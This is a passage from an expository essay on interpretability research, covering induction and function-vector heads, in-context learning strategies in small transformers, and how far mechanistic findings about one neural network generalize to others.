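An in-context learner gets better at a task by using examples or earlier text in its prompt. Researchers measure this improvement in two ways, which can give conflicting results for the same network, so the label is less definite than "modular-addition solver".

One measure of in-context learning is few-shot accuracy. A researcher prompts a language model (a network trained to predict text) with perhaps ten English words and their French translations, followed by a new English word. She then checks whether the model continues with the right French word.

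The other measure, the token-loss difference, uses ordinary text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The token-loss difference is the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/16 at the 50th and 1/8 at the 500th, the difference is ln 2, or about 0.69.

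A model can do well on the second measure without learning any task. For example, in a chapter of *Harry Potter*, the name "Dursley" is hard to predict the first time and much easier after that. Translating a new word into French takes more than repeating part of the prompt, because the answer isn't in it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two measures depend on different attention heads.

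### Copying a name and recognizing a task

An induction head predicts that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached "Mrs" for the second time. The mechanism has three steps:

1. In an early layer, every token takes in information from the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now holds a record that "Mrs" came before it.
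2. In a later layer, the second "Mrs" attends to positions whose record matches it, and so finds "Dursley".
3. The head copies "Dursley" to the output, which raises the logit of that token.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found this structure in the weights of a transformer with two attention layers that they had trained to look up an item's label in a list. They explain that one layer would not be enough, because "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" have no information in common at the start. They proved that, in a simplified version of the network, training could change only 19 independent quantities. Three of these, one for each step, accounted for the induction head.

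The same steps work on random tokens, which makes induction heads easy to detect. Yin and Steinhardt gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. A head's induction score is the share of its attention during the second pass that goes to the token that followed the current token in the first pass.

To complete the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model must supply "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. In 2023 two groups of researchers found attention heads that help with such tasks. To identify them, a researcher records a head's average output over many prompts for one task. She then shuffles the answers in a prompt, so that the examples no longer show the task, and replaces the head's output with the stored average. If this makes the right answer much more probable, the head is a function-vector head. Adding up the averages for the heads with the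 largest effects gives the function vector for the task. In most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, adding this vector while the model processed shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy. So the vector seems to carry something like the instruction "name the capital", and other parts of the model presumably supply "Cairo".

Researchers identify induction heads by how they operate, but function-vector heads by the effect of their output. "Function-vector head" is therefore itself a functional kind, and its members might produce their outputs in different ways.

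### Removing heads from twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, four GPT-2 models, and one version of Llama 2. In each model they took the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. In seven of the twelve models, no head was on both lists, and in the others the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

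This correlation matters for ablation, the practice of disabling part of a network to see what it contributes. Yin and Steinhardt replaced a head's output with its average over all tasks, so that it carried no information about the current task. They ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads this way and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts for each. They computed the function-vector scores on 26 other tasks, so that they did not test the heads on the same tasks they had used to select them.

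They first removed the highest-scoring heads of each kind. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, which in turn did more than removing random heads. They then removed induction heads while sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

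The results for the token-loss difference were nearly the opposite. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although this gap shrank as the models grew. In the smallest models, neither removal had much effect.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the Pythia models through training, which takes 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which then declined. No head changed in the other direction. A researcher might correctly call one of these heads an induction head at step 5,000, but that description would be wrong for the same head in the finished model.

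Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because they attend to more things. They find this harder to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that show little sign of induction.

### Induction over symbols

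The effect of a function-vector head does not show how the head recognizes a task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) proposed an answer for one type of task. They gave the language model Llama3-70B sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow a rule, such as "cat dog cat", "sun tree sun" and "pen cup". The rule is ABA, so the next token should be "pen". The model got 95 per cent of such problems right.

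They describe three stages, each with its own attention heads. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within an example and mark the last one as an A or a B, depending on which earlier token it matches. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend to the last tokens of the earlier examples and predict that another A comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that A stands for in the unfinished example, which is "pen".

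To test this, the researchers transferred the outputs of heads between prompts in which the same token had different roles, and the model's answers changed as expected. When they removed the most important heads of any of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing less important heads from the same layers had that effect only when they removed almost all of them.

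Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same heads, because the scores for the two correlated at 0.82 across the heads of this model. The symbolic induction score correlated at only 0.13 with the score for ordinary induction, although earlier researchers had suggested that ordinary induction heads might also handle abstract patterns.

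That may hold only for this sort of task. The researchers measured both scores in a single model, on two rules about repeated tokens, and used only 20 prompts for the transfers. "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing" contains no repeated tokens to mark as A or B, so a function-vector head would have to detect that task some other way. The heads' outputs also retained some information about the particular tokens, so the symbols are only approximate.

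### Was the first claim about jadeite?

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues traced most of the in-context learning of transformers to induction heads. According to Yin and Steinhardt, the initial evidence came from small attention-only networks with one to three layers. Induction heads appeared in these networks during training at the same time as the token-loss difference improved, and removing the heads made it worse. Later researchers widely regarded induction heads as the key to few-shot learning in large language models too.

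This looks like Kim's story of the jade records, with small networks as the jadeite and large ones as the nephrite. The comparison partly fits, because function-vector heads become more important as models grow, so the small networks were a poor guide to the large ones. But Pythia 70M already depended on both kinds of head, so the change with size was partly a change in proportion, which the correlation between the two scores had hidden.

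Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to the change from one measure to the other. Kim's argument isn't needed to explain the mistake of testing one property and drawing a conclusion about another. Someone who tests the colour of a thousand pieces of jadeite and then makes a claim about their melting point has made that mistake, even though no nephrite is involved. On the original measure, the claim about induction heads held up fairly well in the larger models.

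The original claim also held that, during training, many kinds of in-context learning begin when induction heads suddenly appear. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two models with about a billion weights each. For one model, they left out of the training loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair of tokens. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss and removed most of the reward for copying.

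After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7 per cent of the time and the other model 13.3 per cent. A control model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5 per cent, so the difference came from which tokens they left out, not how many.

They then waited until the end of training and measured few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks whose answers the model cannot simply look up. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. They therefore repeated the test with examples in which the right answer never appeared.

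| Tasks | Examples | Ordinary training | Little reward for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | Right answer may appear | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 | Right answer never appears | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three about whole sentences | Right answer may appear | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three about whole sentences | Right answer never appears | 4.7% | 18.1% |

Overall, the model with little reward for copying did about as well as the ordinary one, and better when the examples excluded the right answer. On the three tasks about sentences, much of the ordinary model's success seems to have come from repeating an answer in the prompt, which would explain the difference. That last comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary model, though, because if every example has the same one of two labels, it is reasonable to guess that label again.

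These accuracies are low, and the main results come from one training run for each method. The altered training also left some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, and function-vector heads still developed. Induction heads could therefore still help function-vector heads form, but the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads doesn't seem to be necessary.

Şahin and colleagues also found that the altered model's token-loss difference, as usually measured, got worse during training, while the ordinary model's suddenly improved. When they counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the altered model did at least as well as the ordinary one. Someone who defined in-context learning by the usual measure would conclude that the altered model had become worse at it, even though its few-shot accuracy on these tasks was about the same as the ordinary model's.

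### Three ways to fit a line

Large language models are hard to analyze, so researchers also train small transformers on invented tasks. In one common task, each prompt contains pairs of numbers, x and y, where y is a slope w times x plus a little noise. The slope changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to estimate it from the pairs and predict y for a new x.

Suppose a network has trained on only two slopes, 2 and −2, with values of x around 1 or 2. It might use any of three strategies. (The example is invented, and experiments usually have lists of numbers in place of x.)

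The first is gradient descent, which starts from a guess and adjusts it to reduce the squared error. Starting from w = 0, one step of size 0.19 gives

w = 0.19 × Σxy,

where Σ means that we add up the values for all the examples. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers learn in context by gradient descent.

The second is ridge regression, which looks for the slope with the smallest squared error but adds a penalty for steep slopes. With a penalty of 0.25, the solution is

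w = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25).

The third strategy is to average over the slopes that occurred in training. The network considers only 2 and −2, weights each by how well it fits the examples, and averages their predictions. The table shows what each strategy predicts for x = 3 with a noise variance of 0.25.

| Examples (x, y) | One gradient step | Ridge regression | Average over trained slopes | Right answer |
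|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 5.70 | 5.71 | 6.00 | 6 |
| (1, 1), (2, 2) | 2.85 | 2.86 | 6.00 | 3 |
| (2, 4), (4, 8) | 22.80 | 5.93 | 6.00 | 6 |

On the first prompt, which resembles those in training, the three strategies nearly agree. The second prompt has a new slope, 1. The averaging strategy still predicts 6, because it considers only the slopes 2 and −2, and 2 fits the examples far better. The third prompt has a familiar slope but larger values of x. A gradient step of 0.19 is now much too big, so the prediction overshoots. A researcher who tested networks only on prompts like the first could not tell which strategy they used or what they would predict on the other two.

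Ridge regression is also a Bayesian average, but over all possible slopes. It gives the best prediction if slopes follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and a variance of 1 gives the penalty of 0.25 used here. So the second and third strategies both weight hypotheses by the evidence, but they allow different hypotheses.

### Strategies that come and go

The number of training tasks strongly affects which strategy a network learns. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on different numbers of regression tasks. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks did as well as possible on those tasks but could not solve new ones, while networks trained on many more could. Above roughly 2,900 tasks, their learning curves looked like that of a network trained on unlimited tasks.

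Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, extended this to three settings: linear regression, a classification task, and estimating the mixture of balls in an urn from the balls drawn so far. They compared each network's predictions with those of two ideal predictors, a memorizing one that averages over the tasks seen in training and a generalizing one that averages over the whole distribution from which those tasks came. In the regression setting, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression.

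Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks first resembled the generalizing predictor and later the memorizing one, so a network could learn to solve new tasks and then lose the ability just because training continued.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorizing predicts the training data better, but the network has to store every task. Let N be the number of training steps, ΔL the amount by which memorizing lowers the loss, and C the cost of its greater complexity. The balance between the strategies is

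η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C,

and the weight on the memorizing predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)). When η is −3 this weight is about 0.05, when η is 0 it is 0.5, and when η is 3 it is about 0.95. Early in training the cost C dominates, so the network generalizes. The first term grows with N, and eventually the network memorizes. More tasks raise C and delay the change.

The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted only three numbers to the networks, γ, α and one that adjusts the penalty for complexity, and then predicted the networks' outputs very closely without using their weights. In regression, their formula accounted for 97 per cent of the variance on average. It was less accurate on the very long runs needed to observe the change with more tasks. For 512 urns they trained for 10 million steps, compared with 100,000 for up to 128 urns,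 and the change no longer happened when the formula predicted.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside networks that lose the ability to learn in context. They trained transformers with two layers of attention to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labelled characters, then another drawing of one of them for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either read the answer from the prompt or remember it.

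The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to test whether the network relied on the prompt or on memory. A network that relies on the prompt gives the swapped label, and one that relies on memory gives the usual one. The networks relied on the prompt early in training and on memory by the end.

But the networks still used the prompt. When the right label was missing from it, they did barely better than chance. They had learned to pick, from the labels in the prompt, the one they had memorized for that character. Such a network counts as an in-context learner under the loose definition, since the prompt improves its answers, but not under the test with swapped labels.

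The two strategies also shared parts. The heads in the second layer functioned almost the same way before and after the change, while those in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. So the network still had the heads that researchers would call induction heads after it had stopped learning new labels from the prompt. Sharing also helped the earlier strategy develop. New networks learned slowly when the labels could be predicted only from the prompt, but they learned quickly when the researchers gave them the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memory.

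Singh and colleagues found that the networks kept their earlier strategy of relying on the prompt if the prompt contained exactly the same drawing as the question. This was also true of transformers with 12 layers.

### What carries over from one learner to another

That in-context learners improve with examples is a definitional generalization, but how fast they improve is not. In the regression example, suppose that slopes follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and that x² averages about 1. After n examples, the expected squared error of ridge regression's slope is about

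0.25 / (n + 0.25).

This error is 0.024 after ten examples and 0.012 after twenty, so doubling the examples roughly halves it. A network that averages over the slopes 2 and −2 usually needs only one example when the slope is one of those two. When the slope is 1, it will still predict a slope of 2 after a thousand examples. A gradient step of fixed size can even get worse with more examples, because Σxy keeps growing. So we can project one network's rate of improvement to another only if we know something about the strategy, or about how familiar the tasks are.

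Finding induction heads in some ordinary transformers is good evidence that others have them too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight of the small language models it examined. The best head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. But whether this pattern holds depends on how researchers build and train the models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion weights and an extra component that copies tokens directly from the prompt. These models copied better than ordinary models of that size but had only 4 induction heads in one test, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

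The effects of ablation generalize less well across models. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the single best induction head clearly impaired copying in one OPT model and two Pythia models, but had a weak or statistically insignificant effect in the GPT-2 models. A high induction score therefore did not show how much removing the head would impair copying. The GPT-2 models may have other heads that can take over.

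The task matters too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. With all their induction heads removed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted these sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion was severely impaired. Yin and Steinhardt had found that models of similar size could lose many induction heads with little effect on few-shot accuracy. The two results are compatible if the artificial sequences reward copying and most of the few-shot tasks do not. We can therefore expect the next transformer to need its induction heads for repeating sequences, but we shouldn't expect the same for translation.

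In 2024 William Tong and Cengiz Pehlevan reported that multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads, can also learn in context on small regression and classification tasks. Findings about induction heads or function-vector heads therefore cannot apply to these networks. But ridge regression and averaging over trained tasks describe what a network predicts, so researchers can look for them in a network of any design.

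Behaviour on unfamiliar problems varies a great deal, even among language models. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) devised a test with made-up words. A prompt might explain that the ending "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. It then shows three of the four combinations of size and number, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asks for the fourth, many big wugs. Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

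Six of the 17 models gave the copied answer at least 70 per cent of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it at most 30 per cent, and three fell in between. Size did not determine which answer a model favoured. Pythia-12B mostly copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, mostly combined the definitions. The copying models took some account of the question. When the researchers altered these models' internal representation of the requested number, the models could switch to a combination that the prompt had shown, but they rarely produced the missing one.

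The order in which a model learns to do this generalizes somewhat better. In the model OLMo-2-7B, between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, the word "many" began to influence the choice between the two answers more than the conflicting example did. The model's accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the missing form without a list of choices at about 3.6 trillion. Yang, Guo and colleagues looked at sixteen series of models from several laboratories. Only four clearly learned to combine the definitions, but in each of those the shift in influence came no later than the rise in accuracy. When the researchers trained a model directly on the test, however, the two changes happened together, or accuracy rose first. The order seems to depend on training on general text, so we can't expect it in every network that learns the task.

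### Does optimal prediction explain the regularities?

Shepard could explain why pigeons and people would generalize along the same curve by working out what a good solution to their problem looks like. A similar explanation might apply to in-context learners. Training rewards accurate prediction, whatever mechanism produces it, so networks trained on the same problem should make similar predictions.

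Wurgaft and colleagues' results support this. They varied the width of the networks, the length of the prompts and the complexity of the tasks, and the same formula described the networks' predictions each time. If someone trains another small transformer on a mixture of regression tasks, we have a good idea of what it will predict after a given number of steps, even if we don't know how its heads divide the work.

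But all these networks had a similar design, with a single attention head in each layer. The researchers also had to fit the three numbers separately for each setting. They found, for example, that the penalty for complexity is smaller in wider networks, which therefore memorize more. So the explanation depends on facts about the networks as well as the problem they solve. It also covers only what a network predicts, so we can't use it to work out which heads we could remove without harm.

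The explanation is also less informative about unfamiliar tasks. The memorizing predictor predicts the training data best but does badly on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues can explain why a network would generalize anyway only by also assuming that networks favour simple solutions. Their formula so far covers only prompts from training tasks, and they leave extending it to new tasks for future work.

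For a language model, nobody can write down the best possible predictor of text. Even if we assume that all 17 models in the test with made-up words had learned to predict ordinary text well, we could not have inferred that Pythia-12B would copy and Qwen3-1.7B would not.

Even when we know what the best predictions are, several strategies may produce them. In the experiment with handwritten characters, a network could get every training prompt right by reading the label from the prompt, by remembering it, or by using its memory to choose between the two labels shown. These strategies are equally accurate on the training prompts, and the networks moved from the first to the third during training. Which one lasted depended on whether the prompt repeated the same drawing or showed a different drawing of the same character.

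## How should a researcher generalize from the networks examined to the rest?

A researcher who has analyzed four modular-addition networks can't tell from the answers of other networks whether they work the same way, and they may not. She could limit her claims to networks that share a mechanism. She could keep making claims about all modular-addition solvers, but examine a more varied sample. Or she could look for a class that is narrower than the functional kind and broader than a single mechanism.

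### One mechanism at a time

The most cautious policy follows Kim's local reductions. Under it, a researcher states her results for pizzas, or for transformers with constant attention, and claims nothing about solvers in general. Finding a network that isn't a pizza can't refute a claim about pizzas. But anyone who wants to apply the claim to a new network must first determine whether that network is a pizza.

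*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, with a system that applies one rule to every pair. The two can give identical answers with identical confidence, but they respond differently to changes. Changing one entry in the table can leave the others as they were, while any change to the rule affects every sum. For a modulus p, the table allows p²(p − 1) independent small changes to the predictions, and the rule allows only p − 1. For p = 59, these counts are 201,898 and 58.

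This count can't identify the mechanism of a trained network, because the count depends on which changes we permit. In networks trained on modulus 5, Lžičař counted 100 independent changes when every weight could vary freely, but 4 when the changes had to treat all sums alike. So a researcher needs a hypothesis about the mechanism, and some independent evidence for it, before she can use the test. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a similarly high standard by requiring a faithful explanation of a network to match its activity at each layer as well as its outputs.

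*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests for the pizza mechanism in networks trained with several different learning rules. Adding pizza terms to a formula made of clock-like waves raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for an artificial pizza. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every network. These results count strongly against the pizza mechanism, but they don't establish the clock mechanism, since networks that join their two embeddings also score high on distance irrelevance.

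Finding out whether two networks share a mechanism may be easier than describing the mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) alter the parts of a network that a task does not depend on, to produce variants that should still work the same way. They then check whether each variant's internal representations are closer to those of its parent or to those of the other network. If closeness does not help identify a variant's parent, the score is near 1 and the two networks probably share a mechanism. If each variant is always closer to its own parent, the score is 0.

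Sun and Toneva tried this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a language model should finish with "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family. Between the families the average was 0.13, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families handle the task differently. However, Sun and Toneva knew which parts to alter only because other researchers had already located the relevant ones, so a researcher who uses the method must still find the mechanism, even without having to describe it.

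They also hand-coded six ways of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. The different sorting methods scored 0.43 against one another on average, but 0.01 against the counting methods. If sharing a mechanism is a matter of degree, a researcher who reports results "for one mechanism" also has to decide how much difference to allow within it.

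She can avoid most of this work by sorting networks by architecture, which she can identify from the code. Architecture was the better guide to how many frequencies a network learns, and it can matter in language models too. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), intervening on a single attention head could flip 43 to 63 per cent of answers in models with standard attention, but only 20 per cent in models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their calculation. Most interpretability research has used models with standard attention, while many newer models use grouped-query attention.

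The same paper found that representations in different models were very similar in the layers before the models settled on an answer (0.875, where 1 is a perfect match) and much less similar afterwards (0.274). It concludes that findings about early processing, such as induction heads, should transfer between architectures, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not. Similar representations are weak support for this prediction, because the paper also reports that some features the models share have no effect on their answers.

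### What two networks can have in common

To keep making claims about the whole functional kind, a researcher needs a wide sample, which researchers seldom have. According to *Position* (2026), most studies of circuits (groups of components that carry out a task) cover a single model and often a single checkpoint (a copy saved at one moment in training). When someone finds a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 model, we usually don't know whether the next larger one has it, or whether the same model would have it if it were trained from different random starting values.

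Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what researchers can infer about unexamined models from a claim about the mechanism of one language model. He identifies a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and observes that the field has not agreed on what a representative sample is. Existing models are also not a random sample of possible models, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes.

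It is also unclear which components of another model a finding would generalize to. If the third head in layer 4 of one model copies names, we have no reason to expect the third head in layer 4 of another to do the same, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott borrows from neuroscience, where researchers compare cells in animals whose circuits differ, and proposes five ways components of two models might correspond.

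| Type of correspondence | What the components share |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same thing |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Developmental | They appear at the same point in training |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations |

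Trott regards only functional correspondence as necessary for saying that two circuits do the same job. If we pick out a type of head by its function, functional correspondence holds by definition, and the further generalizations have to come from the rest of the list. Which other similarities also hold by definition depends on how we define the head. For example, induction heads have similar relations to other heads in every model, but Trott notes that this is part of what makes them induction heads. By contrast, researchers had to discover that induction heads appear at similar times and depths.

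Trott tested positional and developmental correspondence on "1-back" heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. An induction head relies on a head of this sort for its first step. He used Pythia models of four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and nine versions of each that differed in their random seed, the number that fixes the random values used in training. He examined all 36 at 16 checkpoints, while they processed ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every head and sentence he calculated

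R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1),

where n is the number of tokens, A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that token i gives to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. If a sentence has four tokens and the shares are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, R is 0.7. To follow a model's development, Trott took its highest-scoring head at each checkpoint.

In all four model sizes, 1-back attention rose sharply at about step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had been trained on roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

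The position of the heads varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, there was little consistency beyond a tendency for the heads to be in the middle layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports the same contrast for heads that help a model distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. This ability developed in much the same way across the seeds of Pythia-14M, but the key heads were in different layers.

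Trott's correlations make the agreement in timing look a little stronger than it is. The curves of two models of the same size but with different seeds correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of models of different sizes at 0.95. But any two curves that stay low, rise and then level off will correlate highly, even if one rises somewhat later. Most of the checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps, so the test could easily have missed later differences. Trott calls it a key limitation that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

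One objection is that 1-back heads are too simple and the models too closely related. Trott replies that he chose an easy case on purpose. If findings did not generalize even between seeds of one architecture trained on the same text, there would be little hope of generalizing elsewhere. Another objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in any new model, making generalization unnecessary. Trott answers that we would still want a theory of what makes models alike, if only to organize the results. Tools also cannot analyze networks that do not exist yet.

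In an appendix to the paper, Trott compared how far the seeds of each model size were from the other sizes with how far they were from one another. The ratio of the first distance to the second was 11.4 for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and between 2.4 and 4.0 for the others. Someone who studied nine seeds of Pythia-14M, which takes the least compute to run, would find that they agreed almost perfectly, but would be studying the least typical of the four sizes.

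### Twenty networks of one mechanism

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of modular-addition solvers make errors after losing one circle. Suppose also that the solvers use four equally common mechanisms, and that the true shares for these are 90, 70, 30 and 10 per cent. The share for all solvers is then 50 per cent.

If she tests twenty networks that all use the mechanism whose networks most often have errors, she will find errors in about eighteen. Her estimate of 90 per cent will be wrong by 40 points, yet the usual formula gives it a standard error of only 7 points. If she tests five networks of each mechanism, she will find errors in about ten and estimate the overall share correctly, with a standard error of 9 points. The first sample looks slightly more precise because its networks resemble one another.

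More generally, let B be the variance between the mechanisms' shares and W the average variance within a mechanism. Here B is 0.10 and W is 0.15. If all twenty networks have one mechanism, and which one it is depends on luck, the expected squared error is

B + W/20.

With five networks of each mechanism, it is only W/20. Testing more networks of the same mechanism shrinks the second term but does not reduce B, so testing twenty thousand of them would still be worse than testing five of each.

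| How she chooses twenty networks | Typical error if shares are 90, 70, 30 and 10% | Typical error if all shares are 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All of one mechanism | 33 points | 11 points |
| At random from all solvers | 11 points | 11 points |
| Five of each mechanism | 9 points | 11 points |

In the last column the mechanisms do not differ in the property, so a uniform sample does no harm. Random samples in the table do nearly as well as samples with five of each mechanism, and the researcher can draw them without identifying any mechanism. But nobody can draw at random from a population that includes networks not yet trained. In practice she has to vary the seeds, architectures and sizes, and hope that the mechanisms vary with them.

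Training networks in different ways may not produce a more varied sample. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the logits of networks that differed only in their random seed correlated at 0.446, and those of networks trained with different learning rules at between 0.427 and 0.467. By this measure, changing the learning rule added no variety beyond what changing the seed had provided. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found more variety by changing the architecture. If they had left out the networks that join their embeddings, they would have found discs almost everywhere in the first layer and might have concluded that every network that solves the task has one.

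Even a perfect sample gives the researcher only an average. In the example, the average of 50 per cent is a poor prediction for any particular network, because no mechanism leads to errors in close to half of the networks that use it. The average can also change while every mechanism stays the same. If a new training method becomes popular and 70 per cent of next year's networks use the first mechanism, while 10 per cent use each of the others, the share of networks that make errors will rise from 50 to 74 per cent. Kim could point out that we can also average the melting points of jadeite and nephrite, and that the result would depend on how much of each was in the box.

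### Rules and pieces

McGrath and Russin (2024) argue in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that, even if the function is what matters and many mechanisms can carry it out, it does not follow that a researcher who studies a functional kind by sampling can ignore how the individual networks work inside.

McGrath and Russin distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Psychology is ontologically autonomous if its kinds are not identical with physical kinds, and multiple realization supports this, given some plausible assumptions. Psychology is methodologically autonomous if psychologists can and must study the mind without studying the brain or any artificial counterpart. McGrath and Russin deny that multiple realization supports methodological autonomy at all.

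Their example is chess. People can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a screen, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules can learn nothing about strategy from the shape of the pieces. But someone who has to work out the rules by watching could learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move the same way. This clue is useful even though a game played with coconuts might not provide it.

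McGrath and Russin argue that two opposing arguments depend on the same mistaken assumption, that multiple realization would make the brain irrelevant to psychology. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks might be "mere implementations" of the symbolic systems that psychologists already described, so psychologists could ignore them. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that mental states could not be multiply realized, because neuroscience had plainly helped psychology.

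Modular addition is like chess for someone who knows the rules. Its definition fixes every answer, so looking inside a network that computes it can't teach us anything more about the function. In-context learning is more like a game whose rules we are still working out. By looking inside language models, researchers found that induction heads and function-vector heads contribute to different measures of in-context learning, which is a reason to divide it into more than one functional kind. McGrath and Russin similarly argue that psychological terms such as "executive function" are vague enough that a working network might lead us to revise them.

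McGrath and Russin's argument is about how we discover things, but Kim's is about how far those discoveries generalize. The observer who infers from the pawns' shape that they move alike has learned something about chess in general, because every set follows the same rules. If she also notices that the pawns tip over easily, that is true only of sets whose pawns have narrow bases. McGrath and Russin give no general method for telling in advance which discoveries will generalize.

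### A class in the middle

The researcher might do better to look for what stays the same and define her class by that. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, as the last of five principles for research on mechanisms. They advise researchers who have an account of a mechanism to test which parts of it survive a change of seed, task or scale, and to be ready to move to a more abstract description.

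Stability often increases with abstraction. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, a type of auxiliary network, to break down a model's activity into separate features. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different seed, often fewer than half the features reappear, though broader clusters of related features may be more consistent.

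For modular addition, a suitable class might be networks whose hidden units follow waves. This class includes clocks, pizzas and the networks that join their embeddings, but not a lookup table. A researcher can check whether a network belongs by analyzing its hidden units one at a time, without working out how they combine to produce an answer. Kim could accept this class because its members share an internal feature. However, it covers fewer networks than a kind defined by function, and it supports fewer conclusions than a single mechanism would. For example, knowing that a network uses waves doesn't tell her whether it has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

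The right class of networks to generalize over seems to depend on what the researcher wants to predict. For some predictions she would want a narrower class, such as networks with a disc in the first layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend a similar view about how to divide a network into parts. They reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition, and say that the most useful level of description depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, detect deception or understand how a network generalizes.

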